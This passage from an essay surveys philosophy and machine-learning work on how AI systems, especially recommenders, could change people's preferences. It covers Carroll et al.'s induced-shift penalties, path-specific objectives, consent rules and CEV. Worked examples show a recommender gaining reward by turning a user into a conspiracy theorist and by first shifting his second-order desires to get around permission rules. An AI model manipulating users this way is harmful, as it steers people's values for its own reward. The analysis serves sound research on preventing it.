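On this view, Derek should become a poet if he thinks poetry is worth being unhappy for, and stop when he later comes to hate it. An assistant that followed his present aims would encourage him at first and then help him leave. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues describe a system that makes a new plan at every step using the person's current preferences, and it treats Derek this way. If his ambition returns after he gives up, the assistant will start encouraging him again, and he could spend his life repeatedly taking up poetry and quitting.

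A more serious objection is that an assistant lacks the young man's reason for favouring present values. He favours them because he believes in them, whereas the assistant only knows that they are the ones he has today. Parfit mentions another reason for other people to respect someone's present desires: overriding them infringes his autonomy, even when it would be better for him. But if a system has just changed what Bob wants, that reason applies equally to his new desires.

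Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and prefer being married if she doesn't. On his view, a life should be judged by how the person feels about it while leading it, not by how she would have felt about it had she never led it. Derek's dreams of being a poet therefore don't count. He would hate his life as a poet, while his life otherwise would be tolerable with one regret, so he should stay as he is.

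This seems like the kindest advice for Derek, but it strongly favors whatever makes people content. The altered Bob feels wonderful about his life, so the rule seems to recommend altering him. Pettigrew gives a milder example. Aneri can work in conservation, which suits her present values, or join the police, where she would come to value conformity more. The police job would then suit her very slightly better than the conservation job suits her now. If the fit between her job and her values determines how she feels, Bykvist's rule recommends the police job for that slight gain. Applying the rule also requires comparing how Aneri would feel under each set of values, and we again lack a scale for that comparison.

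Relying only on what all of someone's possible selves agree on, as a defender of ParetoUD might prefer, can conflict with how he feels about his life. Bykvist warns in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that we risk incoherence if preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us. Suppose a man lives by the sea and likes it, but thinks he would like the mountains even more. If he moved there, he would become gloomy and dislike both places, the sea more than the mountains. He prefers the mountains wherever he lives, so they are better for him. But he likes his life only by the sea, so the sea is good for him and the mountains are bad. Something bad for him would then be better for him than something good. ParetoUD would let a system move him to the mountains, while Bykvist's 2006 rule would leave him by the sea. I don't think it's obvious that the preference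 his possible selves share should take priority.

Pettigrew doesn't pick a winner among a person's selves. He treats them as a group and averages. The value of a life is

$$U(\text{life}) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(\text{life})$$

where $u_i$ is how much self $i$ values that life and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. His project description from the University of Bristol compares this to pooling the judgements of climate scientists about future sea levels. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, explains why the other selves get a say. My decisions affect my future selves, so I seem to owe their values some consideration, though I may be allowed to give my own a bit more weight. If my past selves made sacrifices that put me where I am, I may owe them something as well.

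Suppose the ambitious Derek values the poet's life at 10 and an ordinary life at 2, and that as a poet he would value the poet's life at −10. If he never becomes a poet, he stays ambitious, so the ordinary life is worth 2. If he does become one, and his ambitious self has weight $w$ and his poet self $1-w$, the poet's life is worth $10w - 10(1-w)$, or $20w - 10$. He should become a poet if $w$ is above 0.6. If we had written the poet's misery as −20 instead of −10, $w$ would have to be above about 0.73. So the answer depends on both the weights and the scale, and using a larger number for a self's misery can have the same effect as giving that self more weight.

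Parfit's arguments count against this proposal. Giving past selves much weight could oblige a man to keep paying for Venice, and giving future selves much weight requires Nagel's young man to accommodate values he despises. Pettigrew can reply that small weights keep these demands small, so his proposal depends heavily on how he sets the weights.

All these rules assume that someone can know what the poet's life would be worth to Derek. L. A. Paul questions this in *Transformative Experience* (2014), arguing that some experiences, such as having a first child, can't be understood in advance and also change what people care about most. Nobody can assign them a value just by imagining them. Paul suggests deciding instead by whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one will become. On this view, Derek may choose or decline poetry depending on whether he wants to find that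 out.

An assistant that knew everything could tell him that he will hate it. Paul worries that someone who defers to such a forecast is no longer choosing from his own point of view. But curiosity is a weak test of which changes to welcome. Bob might be curious about life as a conspiracy theorist, just as Frankfurt's doctor was curious about craving a drug he had no wish to take.

### Can the weights be neutral?

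If developers could set Pettigrew's weights by some neutral rule, they wouldn't need to decide which changes in a person are acceptable. Bob and Diana's cases are a good test of such a rule because their numbers are the same.

If the system leaves Bob alone, he remains his original self and values each step at 10. If it shows him conspiracy theories, and his original self has weight $w$, each step is worth $-100w + 100(1-w)$, or $100 - 200w$, so leaving him alone is better when $w$ is above 0.45. The same threshold applies to Diana. Anyone who wants the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana must give Bob's original self more than 45% of the weight and Diana's less than 45%.

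No rule based only on the numbers and dates can separate the two cases. If the original and altered selves get equal weight, the system leaves both people alone. If each self is weighted by how long it lasts, the rule favors both changes, since a person changed in the first week of a year has an original self with only about 2% of the weight. This rule also rewards the system for acting early, before the original self accumulates much weight. Giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one doesn't separate the cases either, unless someone decides that a conspiracy theorist differs more from Bob than an energetic woman does from a tired one.

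Later selves may deserve more weight because they know more. Diana, once energised, knows what exercise feels like. But people can also approve of a choice later simply because they made it. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high risk of an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child too much to swap it for any other. Her later approval would be sincere, but it would come from her attachment to the child and wouldn't show that she was right not to wait. To tell whether Diana has learned something or is more like Deborah, we have to look at how her preference changed.

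Weights matter less where a person's selves agree. If both versions of Nia prefer daily lessons to none, and the same two versions score the outcomes whatever the app does, then daily lessons beat no lessons under any weights. Developers can also work out how much the weights would have to change to reverse a decision, and sometimes no plausible weights would reverse it. But in Bob's and Diana's cases the problem is that their selves disagree, and the weights seem to depend on a judgement about which changes were legitimate. ParetoUD also relies on such a judgement, because it gives a brainwashed self the same veto as any other.

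Parfit suggests one way to let the person make this judgement. He allows that a desire may deserve less weight if the person who has it regrets having it. But the natural Bob would regret becoming a conspiracy theorist, and the conspiracy theorist wouldn't, so someone still has to decide whose regret counts.

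## Can second-order desires decide which changes in preference are acceptable?

Most changes in preference would divide a person less sharply than Bob's would. Someone who signs up for a wine course hopes to become fussier about wine, and if the course works she is usually glad. This suggests a simple rule that a change in what someone wants is acceptable if she wants to change in that way. Developers who follow this rule only have to ask her whether she wants the change. They don't have to decide whether fussiness about wine is good, or put her old and new tastes on a common scale.

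### Wanting to change, and caring how

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish meta-preferences, which concern what a person's preferences are or will be, from preference-change preferences, which concern how they form. A man may want to like vegetables and be happy to learn by cooking them, but object to someone hypnotising him in his sleep, even though he would wake up liking them. Franklin and colleagues conclude that satisfying someone's meta-preferences isn't enough, because how the preferences change also matters. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people who don't know that something is changing them can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this view, learning and deliberate character-building are acceptable ways to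 change preferences, but manipulation and induced addiction aren't.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply this idea to recommenders. Earlier researchers had tried to remove or penalise a recommender's influence on preferences. One method penalised a system for moving people's preferences away from what they would have become under random recommendations. It would penalise a music app for leading a listener to love jazz, even if she was delighted by the change. Another listener might come to love jazz through the same songs and be dismayed by it, and no causal analysis of the songs would show which listener welcomed the change.

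They also point out that someone can dislike a preference without wanting to lose it. For example, he may wish he didn't enjoy a trashy film but have no plans to stop enjoying it. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, because he feels he is missing out. So "Would you like to stop enjoying this?" is a better question for a developer to ask than "Do you wish you didn't enjoy this?"

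Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask a user's permission before showing her anything that would change her preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also show her the tastes it has inferred, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let her say whether they are right. Asking permission is harder to do well, because the system would have to predict how each recommendation will change her, and a single video rarely changes anyone much. A truthful warning before each video might read "no noticeable effect" even if a thousand of them together transformed her.

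Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. For example, a man who hates opera and only faintly wishes he liked it probably shouldn't make himself sit through it. So even supporters of using meta-preferences to judge changes in preference think that wanting to change is only part of what makes a change acceptable.

### Scoring the change itself

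Carroll and colleagues suggested letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another, but they didn't work the idea out. One way to do it is to add a second function to their model. Let

$$M_\theta(\theta_t, a_t, \theta_{t+1})$$

be the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to moving from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$ by means of action $a_t$. Including the action makes room for preference-change preferences, since she can give the same change a high score when an argument brings it about and a low score when hypnosis does. If $\theta$ is the state whose evaluations count, the total becomes

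$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left[R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, M_\theta(\theta_t, a_t, \theta_{t+1})\right]$$

where $\lambda$ is the exchange rate between getting what one wants and becoming who one wants to be. Developers who doubt that any such rate exists can use $M$ as a test instead. They forbid every change that gets a negative score and let the system choose the best policy from what remains. The examples below use $M$ in this way.

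This addition separates Bob from Diana, which no rule based only on their first-order scores could do. Tired Diana scores a nudge to exercise at −100, but she may well want to become someone who likes exercise, so the change gets a positive score. The natural Bob scores conspiracy theories at −100 and doesn't want to become someone who likes them either. Under this test, the trainer may nudge Diana but the recommender must leave Bob alone, which matches many people's intuitions. If Diana doesn't want to be more energetic, the trainer should leave her alone too, which also seems right.

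This is a gain, and it comes entirely from how Bob and Diana judge the ways their own preferences could change. George's argument that markets produce too many unwanted cravings relies on the same kind of information.

### Once Bob approves

The trouble is that Bob's view of the change may change along with him. What follows extends Carroll and colleagues' example in a way that they don't, and the people and answers added to it are invented. Suppose the natural Bob thinks conspiracy theorists are fools and doesn't want to become one. Once he is one, he thinks he has finally woken up, and he is grateful to whoever showed him the videos. Developers could then use any of three rules:

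- The initial rule allows a change if the person wants it beforehand.
- The later rule allows a change if the person is glad of it afterwards.
- The agreement rule allows a change only if both are true.

People have already defended similar rules in the debate about nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented that steer what people choose. According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) call a nudge legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left her better off. Pettigrew (2022) objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing how she judges. He proposed requiring that she judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

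Two more examples show how the rules differ. Gus is proud of needing nobody and thinks wanting company is a weakness. If an assistant drew him into a walking group, he would come to want friends and be glad of the change. Ines wants to become more competitive but would regret it if she did.

| Change | Wants it beforehand? | Glad afterwards? | Initial rule | Later rule | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
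| Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Diana comes to like exercise | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gus comes to want friends | No | Yes | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Ines becomes competitive | Yes | No | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The initial rule protects Bob, but it also keeps Gus from growing in a way he would later value. It also protects whatever the person approves of at the start, so if Bob is already a contented conspiracy theorist when the system starts interacting with him, the system may not help him out of it.

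The later rule lets Gus make friends, but it also permits Bob's conversion. A system that maximises real-time reward under this rule will still convert him, as it would without the rule. A more persuasive system can also satisfy the rule more easily, since a system that can change what people want can often make them glad of the change.

The agreement rule forbids any change that a person rejects either before or after it happens. How much a system can do under this rule depends on its purpose. People who hire a running coach or a language tutor have mostly asked for the changes they will get. But a news feed or a general chatbot changes people in many ways they have never considered, so they have no earlier view for their later view to agree with. Anyone applying the rule must then count the missing view either as refusal, which forbids almost everything that would change them, or as consent,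 which permits any change they failed to think of.

Bob and Gus give the same answers before and after the change, so any rule that uses only those answers must treat them alike. Second-order desires distinguish Bob from Diana but not from Gus, so the same problem recurs at the second level. Asking Gus whether he wants to keep wanting to need nobody would add a third level and lead to the regress that troubled Frankfurt.

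Asking permission more often doesn't help if each change alters the person who gives the next answer. Suppose Bob's distrust of official sources is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and he starts at 0. At every level, he would like to be one point more distrustful and is glad after the change, but he would refuse to move two points at once. A system that moves him one point at a time has his approval before and after every step, yet after ten steps he is at 10, when at 0 he would have refused even 2. If developers instead held the system to what Bob wanted at 0, it could never move him past 1, even with good arguments.

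### How hard are second-order desires to shift?

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could get around their proposal by changing people's meta-preferences, and say nobody knows how easy this would be. We can work out how much the ease matters. Suppose the recommender may show Bob conspiracy theories only if, at that moment, he wants to become someone who likes them. It first shows him milder videos about how brave it is to question everything. These don't change what he likes to watch, but after $k$ steps he wants to become someone who likes conspiracy theories. He scores each of the milder videos 0, whereas he would have given doing nothing a 10. The first conspiracy theory then earns −100 and every later one earns 100, as before.

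Over $H$ steps this earns $-100 + 100(H-k-1)$, or $100H - 100k - 200$, while leaving him alone earns $10H$. Working on his second-order desire therefore pays when

$$H > \frac{100k + 200}{90}$$

| Steps needed to make Bob willing | Shortest horizon at which converting him pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 100 | 114 |

So the harder Bob's second-order desire is to shift, the further ahead a system needs to plan before shifting it becomes worthwhile. But as in Carroll and colleagues' theorem about real-time reward, a gain that keeps accumulating eventually exceeds any fixed loss. A system that looks 50 steps ahead would convert Bob if making him willing took 10 steps, but not if it took 100.

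The difficulty goes away if the system can change Bob's first-order desires but can't change his second-order ones within its horizon. If it made him crave conspiracy theories, he would be like the unwilling addict, watching them every night and wishing he didn't want to. He would reject the change afterwards as well as before, so all three rules would forbid it. But if Gus's second-order desires were just as firm, he would come to want friends and be ashamed of it, and he would never be glad of the change.

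There is very little evidence about which of these situations people are in. Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences, but they cite Pettigrew's philosophical book on changing selves, not a measurement. In their example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat right now without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. The example compares a passing craving with a long-standing aim, but a first-order desire can also be the older of the two. A smoker may have loved cigarettes for thirty years and only recently begun to wish she didn't.

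The month-long chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues could have tested whether chatbots change second-order desires, but it didn't cover them. Cheng and colleagues found that people were surer they were in the right after talking to a flattering AI than after talking to a less flattering one. That belief isn't a second-order desire, but Watson holds that second-order desires get their authority from people's judgements about what is worth doing, and a single conversation changed a similar kind of judgement.

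Franklin and colleagues also observe that people seem to want their ethical views to be consistent. If so, a woman whose desires conflict with her opinion of them can resolve the conflict by changing either, and it may be easier to decide that midnight videos are fine than to stop wanting them. A system could then shift people's second-order desires just by strengthening their first-order ones. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to different systems and asking them every week what they want and what they want to want.

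### Does it matter how Bob came to approve?

Philosophers who write about autonomy have argued for decades about people who endorse desires that somebody else put there. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard and loves it. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, so their dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, when she reflects on her life, endorses it as fully as Ann does. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth isn't. Since their present desires match at every level, the difference must lie in how they came to have them. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. (A smoker who hires a hypnotist is a different case, because she arranged the treatment herself.)

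This seems to be what developers need to distinguish Bob's case from Gus's. Gus went on some walks, noticed that he enjoyed the company and changed his mind, so the assistant worked through his ordinary capacities. But it isn't obvious that the recommender bypassed Bob's. It chose which arguments he saw and in what order, and he may have thought about every one of them. Newspapers and teachers also choose what people think about, so anyone who objects to Bob's conversion has to explain what was wrong with this particular selection.

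John Christman tried to say what an acceptable history looks like in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991). On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three things are true:

1. She didn't resist the desire's development when she was paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
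3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman put more weight on whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on how it came about.

His condition suggests a practical test. Suppose the company shows the converted Bob a full record of what it did, including that it picked each video because people like him tend to keep watching after it. If he feels used and his new enthusiasm fades, his earlier approval was weak evidence that the change was acceptable. Gus, by contrast, would probably just laugh if he learned that the assistant had been hoping he would join the walking group. Developers could try this on real users fairly easily, and it would catch some manipulation that asking "Are you glad?" would miss.

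But Bob might read the record and say that he is grateful anyway. A sufficiently thorough system could also make him indifferent to manipulation, and he would then pass the first of Christman's conditions because of the same manipulation that makes his case objectionable. Christman can reply that such a system inhibits self-reflection. That may be true, but developers would then need to distinguish influences that inhibit reflection from those that lead people to reflect and reach different conclusions, and Bob believes he has never reflected so much.

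Frankfurt didn't think history mattered in this way. In "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975), he held that if someone identifies with the desires that move him, how he came to identify with them is irrelevant to his freedom and moral responsibility. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, he accepted that a manipulator could give someone a new character and that the person would then be responsible for what he did with it. His reason was that circumstances outside our control shape all of us anyway. Ann, for example, didn't choose whatever made her love work, which was perhaps a strict father.

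This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that Ann made herself and Beth didn't. But Frankfurt was asking whether a person acts freely and is responsible for what she does, while a developer needs to know what a system may do to her. Even if Beth's new values are now as much her own as Ann's, the dean still wronged her. So someone could agree with Frankfurt that the converted Bob's desires are fully his, and that nobody should therefore brainwash him back, but still think the company shouldn't have converted him.

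Frankfurt also made an exception for a manipulator who controls someone from moment to moment, because the victim is then more like a puppet than a person with a new character. Many recommenders fall between this case and that of a manipulator who changes someone once and then leaves them alone, because they keep influencing people without controlling their thoughts. If Bob's approval would fade after a month without the feed, it is less clear, even on Frankfurt's view, that the approval is his own.

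### Judging the process

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that human values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems increasingly affect how they change. She concludes that these systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The requirement not to prevent legitimate changes matters because a developer who worries only about manipulation will tend to build a system that keeps people's values as they are.

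Ammann thinks the legitimacy of a change in values depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are good, much as a fair election can be legitimate even if the wrong candidate wins. She gives the example of three people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he hears it. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. The third has no interest in jazz until a recommender shows them a lot of videos about it. Her provisional test is how far the person directs the process and can still slow, stop or redirect it. The attentive listener passes and the cult member fails. She thinks the recommender's user is somewhere in between, since nobody forced them to watch, but they didn't set out to change and the platform may have made it harder to stop.

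The test improves on asking whether people approve, because a developer can check parts of it without trusting anyone's judgement of their own values. For example, a developer can check whether users who ask for less of something get less of it, how quickly that happens, and whether people who try to leave succeed. But people can lose the wish to stop while still being able to. Bob can close the app at any time, but by the third week he doesn't want to. If that counts as losing control, so does falling in love with jazz, which also makes people less inclined to stop listening.

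Being able to stop isn't always necessary, either. A man who enters a drug clinic may ask the staff to ignore his pleas to leave during the first week. He can't change course that week, but the treatment seems acceptable because he chose it in advance. So developers who adopt Ammann's test will sometimes still have to consult what the person wanted beforehand, with the difficulties that brings. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point, not a complete account.

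### What Bob would want if he knew more

Another approach is to ask what Bob would want under better conditions, instead of asking the actual Bob before or after his preferences change. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes this for humanity as a whole, as a way to decide what a very powerful AI should do. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B had he known.

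Yudkowsky extends this from missing facts to missing wisdom. The AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and "were more the people we wished we were". The last condition depends on second-order desires. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and claims that he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants. He adds that the AI should consider only the desires that people would want it to consider.

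This gives a good answer when applied to one person, such as Bob. If the conspiracy theories are false and Bob cares about the truth, then with more knowledge the natural Bob wouldn't believe them and the converted Bob would stop believing them. Both would reach the same view, so developers can reject the conversion without favouring the original Bob just because he came first.

The outcome is less clear when people disagree about values rather than facts. Nagel's young man, who prizes risk now and will prize security in twenty years, may not be wrong about anything at either age. Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions of what people want might lead to different self-consistent end points, although they might also converge. If a person's younger and older selves lead to different end points, developers again have to choose which self to start from. And if a system had already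 shaped Bob's idea of the person he wishes he were, extrapolating from that idea would carry the system's influence forward.

The conditions also need a justification. Franklin and colleagues point out that anyone who defines a person's ideal preferences as the calm, informed and rational ones has already relied on a meta-preference. Some people feel most truly themselves in the more emotional parts of their lives. Carroll and colleagues class Yudkowsky's proposal as a privileged objective and note that nobody could ever be in the ideal state it describes. Developers therefore can't check a prediction about the ideal Bob by asking him.

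Yudkowsky was aware of much of this. He used "muddle" for cases in which someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't, which is close to Derek's trouble with poetry. When there is too much muddle, or the prediction is too uncertain, his AI should leave the matter open, consult a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. It should also be slow to act on what people's distant, improved selves would want, but stop readily if those selves would object.

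This caution is probably the most useful part for ordinary systems, because it treats a predicted objection differently from a predicted approval. Even a shaky prediction that a much wiser Bob would be appalled by the conversion is a reason not to do it. A shaky prediction that a much wiser Gus would be pleased to have friends might justify mentioning the walking group to him once, but not pushing him into it against his present wishes.

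### Wanting values one doesn't yet grasp

Gus may be less firmly opposed to company than he appears in the table. People who later value a change often dimly sensed beforehand that they were missing something, and a yes-or-no question about whether they wanted the change would not have revealed this.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people in this position. Her central example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music has a value she can't yet hear. The student doesn't enjoy the music much, so she can't justify the effort by her enjoyment. She also can't say exactly what she will gain, because she would have to love the music already to know. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", or anticipatory, because they rest on a value she only partly grasps. The student may also rely on reasons she understands better, such as wanting a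 good mark, but she knows they aren't the point and hopes to stop needing them.

Paul had argued that nobody can assign a value in advance to an experience that will transform them. Callard replies, in effect, that becoming someone new is usually a long effort and rarely one big choice. A person acts on a poor understanding of something, comes to understand it a little better, and acts on that. The person's earlier reasons don't have to justify the whole change by themselves, because they improve along the way.

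This gives developers an option between the initial rule and the later rule. A system could help with a change a person is working towards even if she can't describe it well, and look for signs that she is getting better at explaining what she values in it. A student who said in September that classical music was "supposed to be good" might say in December that she loves how a theme comes back changed. Her December remark is better evidence than her saying she is glad, since a person can be glad without having learned anything.

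However, someone could also aspire to be a conspiracy theorist. He senses that the authorities are hiding something, though he can't say what. He reads for months, joins forums and gets steadily better at describing patterns he couldn't see before. To him, this may feel just like learning to hear a symphony. The difference is that the patterns he describes aren't there, unlike what a listener learns to hear in the music. But a system that relies on this difference is judging what is true or worthwhile, and people turned to second-order desires partly so that a system wouldn't make such judgements for them.

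A system that helps the music student also needs a way to determine when to stop. If she says in the third week that she wants to drop the class, she may be feeling the boredom she expected and wanted help getting through, or she may have found out that this music isn't for her. She formed her wish to love the music before she knew much about it, so that wish is weak evidence for either explanation.

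## What methods have been proposed for learning values under these conditions, and what do they leave unsolved?

A music app has to play something for the student who wants to drop her class, even if nobody can say which of her wishes should count. One cautious option is for the app to affect her tastes as little as possible, or at least to gain nothing from affecting them. Researchers have proposed methods for each, hoping to avoid deciding which changes in a person are good.

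### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggested that companies forecast how a new recommender would change people before they launch it. The forecast has three steps:

1. Train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they picked. The network guesses each person's current preferences, and training adjusts it until its guesses predict the next pick well.
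2. Run the new recommender on simulated people whose picks and changing preferences come from this network.
3. Compare the resulting preferences with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the developers are willing to trust.

They use two safe shifts. One is no change at all, and the other is whatever change would happen if the recommender picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. Let $u_t$ be the preferences a person would have at time $t$ under the new recommender, $u_0$ her preferences at the start, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ the ones she would have had under random recommendations. If $r_t(u)$ is the value, judged by preferences $u$, of what she picks at time $t$ under the new recommender, training maximises the expected total of

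$$r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights. A recommender that changes her tastes and then serves the new ones earns points only from the first term.

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly to check such a forecast, so the researchers tested it on simulated people whose preferences changed according to a version of Bernheim and colleagues' model of chosen preferences. Some tastes made these people's choices more predictable, so a recommender could score higher by moving people towards those tastes. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs for recommenders that plan ahead.

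| Whose preferences score the picks | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The person's at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The person's under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalised recommender lost about 30% of its engagement. It did much better on the measures in the other two rows, but it was trained to improve those measures, so the result shows that the penalty worked but doesn't show that people were better off.

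These recommenders trained directly on the simulated people, whereas a company would have to rely on the network's forecasts. The network still ranked the penalised recommender above the ordinary one, but it greatly overestimated the ordinary one. It valued the ordinary recommender's picks at 1.28 by people's starting preferences (the true figure was −0.08) and at 2.05 by their preferences under random recommendations (the true figure was −1.09). It slightly underestimated the penalised recommender on both measures, so its errors favoured the recommender that changed people more.

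The method also needs a rule for how preferences turn into picks. Carroll and colleagues found that their predictions held up well when this rule was somewhat wrong. But their rule is related to the Bradley–Terry formula, and under it Ana's and Ben's identical picks imply the same preferences. If a year of outrage made Ben stop wishing he wanted something else, but he kept picking the same posts, the network would detect no change. The penalty would also apply to changes people welcome, as Ashton and Franklin's example of the delighted jazz listener shows.

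### Removing the reward for influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to make sure a system gains nothing by changing people, rather than trying to keep people as they are. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it could easily do damage. Someone's political beliefs might be an example.

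Suppose a system is considering action $a$, and $\bar a$ is some default action. Let $Z_{\bar a}$ be the way the delicate part of the world would develop after the default. The system then chooses $a$ to maximise

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

The agent calculates its reward as if the person's preferences had followed their default course, but it accounts for its action's effects on everything else.

Their simplest example is a program that earns 10 for reaching an ice cream before it melts and 1 for getting there late. A man is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary program pushes him in and collects its 10. Under the path-specific objective, the calculation assumes that he is still on the path whatever the program does, so pushing him earns nothing and the program goes the long way round. If he ends up in the river by accident, though, the program takes the short path. (Nobody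 gave it a reward for helping him out.)

This objective removes the small extra reward that the music service could earn by changing a listener's tastes. It resembles the natural shifts objective, but it starts again from the listener's actual preferences at each decision. If she has come to love jazz, the service can play her jazz, even if its own recommendations happened to cause the change.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Krueger and colleagues' content recommendation simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They tried three defaults, in which preferences stayed fixed, developed under random recommendations, or moved slightly towards each user's existing favourite. All three slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and none added more than 15% to training time. But preferences still changed, because the simulated users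 became more interested in whatever they saw, so even completely random recommendations had some effect.

A system can change people without gaining anything by it, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hear from many sides. They also describe a case where stability fails. The articles that most interest a man, given his existing beliefs, happen to be ones that would radicalise him, so a system that aimed only to interest him would radicalise him anyway.

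The researchers admit that stability is hard to prove. Experiments alone can't measure the effects used in the objective beyond a single step, so developers must rely on a simulation or further assumptions. Developers also have to decide what counts as delicate. In the recommendation test, the researchers protected users' preferences but let the system build their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. That seems fair for a newspaper, but a company could easily describe a compulsive habit as loyalty.

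### Asking at a better moment

Both of these methods infer what people want from what they choose. Developers could also ask people for more considered judgements, most obviously through surveys. Ranking tweets by survey answers changed what people saw, but it also showed them fewer tweets from their political opponents.

Delayed rating means asking the same person again after a few days. This should reduce the effect of flattery on her rating if the pleasure of it fades before she answers. It helps less if the system has lastingly changed her preferences, because her later answer will reflect that change, and a longer delay gives the system more time to change them.

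Delayed ratings also underrepresent users who have left. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for advice, and a week later 200 of them regret it. If 30% of the satisfied users answer the survey but only 10% of those with regrets do, because most of them have stopped using the chatbot, the company gets 240 good ratings and 20 bad ones. It would then estimate that about 8% of its users have regrets, when the real figure is 20%. Paying a random sample of all users to answer, including those who left, would largely fix this.

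Commitment settings, such as the daily limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, let people restrict a system in advance. They work immediately, without anyone fitting a reward model. If developers also want to learn from these limits, they have to assume that a person was right when setting a limit and wrong when later wanting to exceed it. That was a bad assumption for the woman who chose a café where nothing would tempt her to eat. Training on limits can also give a system an incentive to get people to raise them, if a company rewards it for all the time people spend within their limits.

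### A map of wiser values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) redefine a value as something a person attends to when making a choice and cares about for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper talk, but only the second expresses a value. They take this idea from the philosopher Charles Taylor, and it is close to Watson's distinction between wanting something and valuing it.

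Their process has two stages. In the first, a chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews people about how an AI should answer a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If someone replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what good it protects, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. The chatbot then writes a "values card", which the person can edit. Someone who starts by citing the Bible may end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience.

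In the second stage, GPT-4 writes stories in which an imaginary person moves from one participant's value to another's. Other participants read the stories and say whether the person became wiser. If a majority agree, an arrow runs from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation, and together the arrows form a "moral graph". The PageRank algorithm then finds the values that the arrows lead to. If some people think B improves on A, and others think C improves on B, then C gets some credit from both groups.

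The arrows add information that Bob and Gus could not give about themselves, because they are judgements about changes in values by people who haven't necessarily gone through those changes. Such people might say that Gus became wiser when he came to want friends and that Bob did not when he came to want conspiracy theories, even though both men are glad they changed. Their judgements are useful only if the same system hasn't already changed them too.

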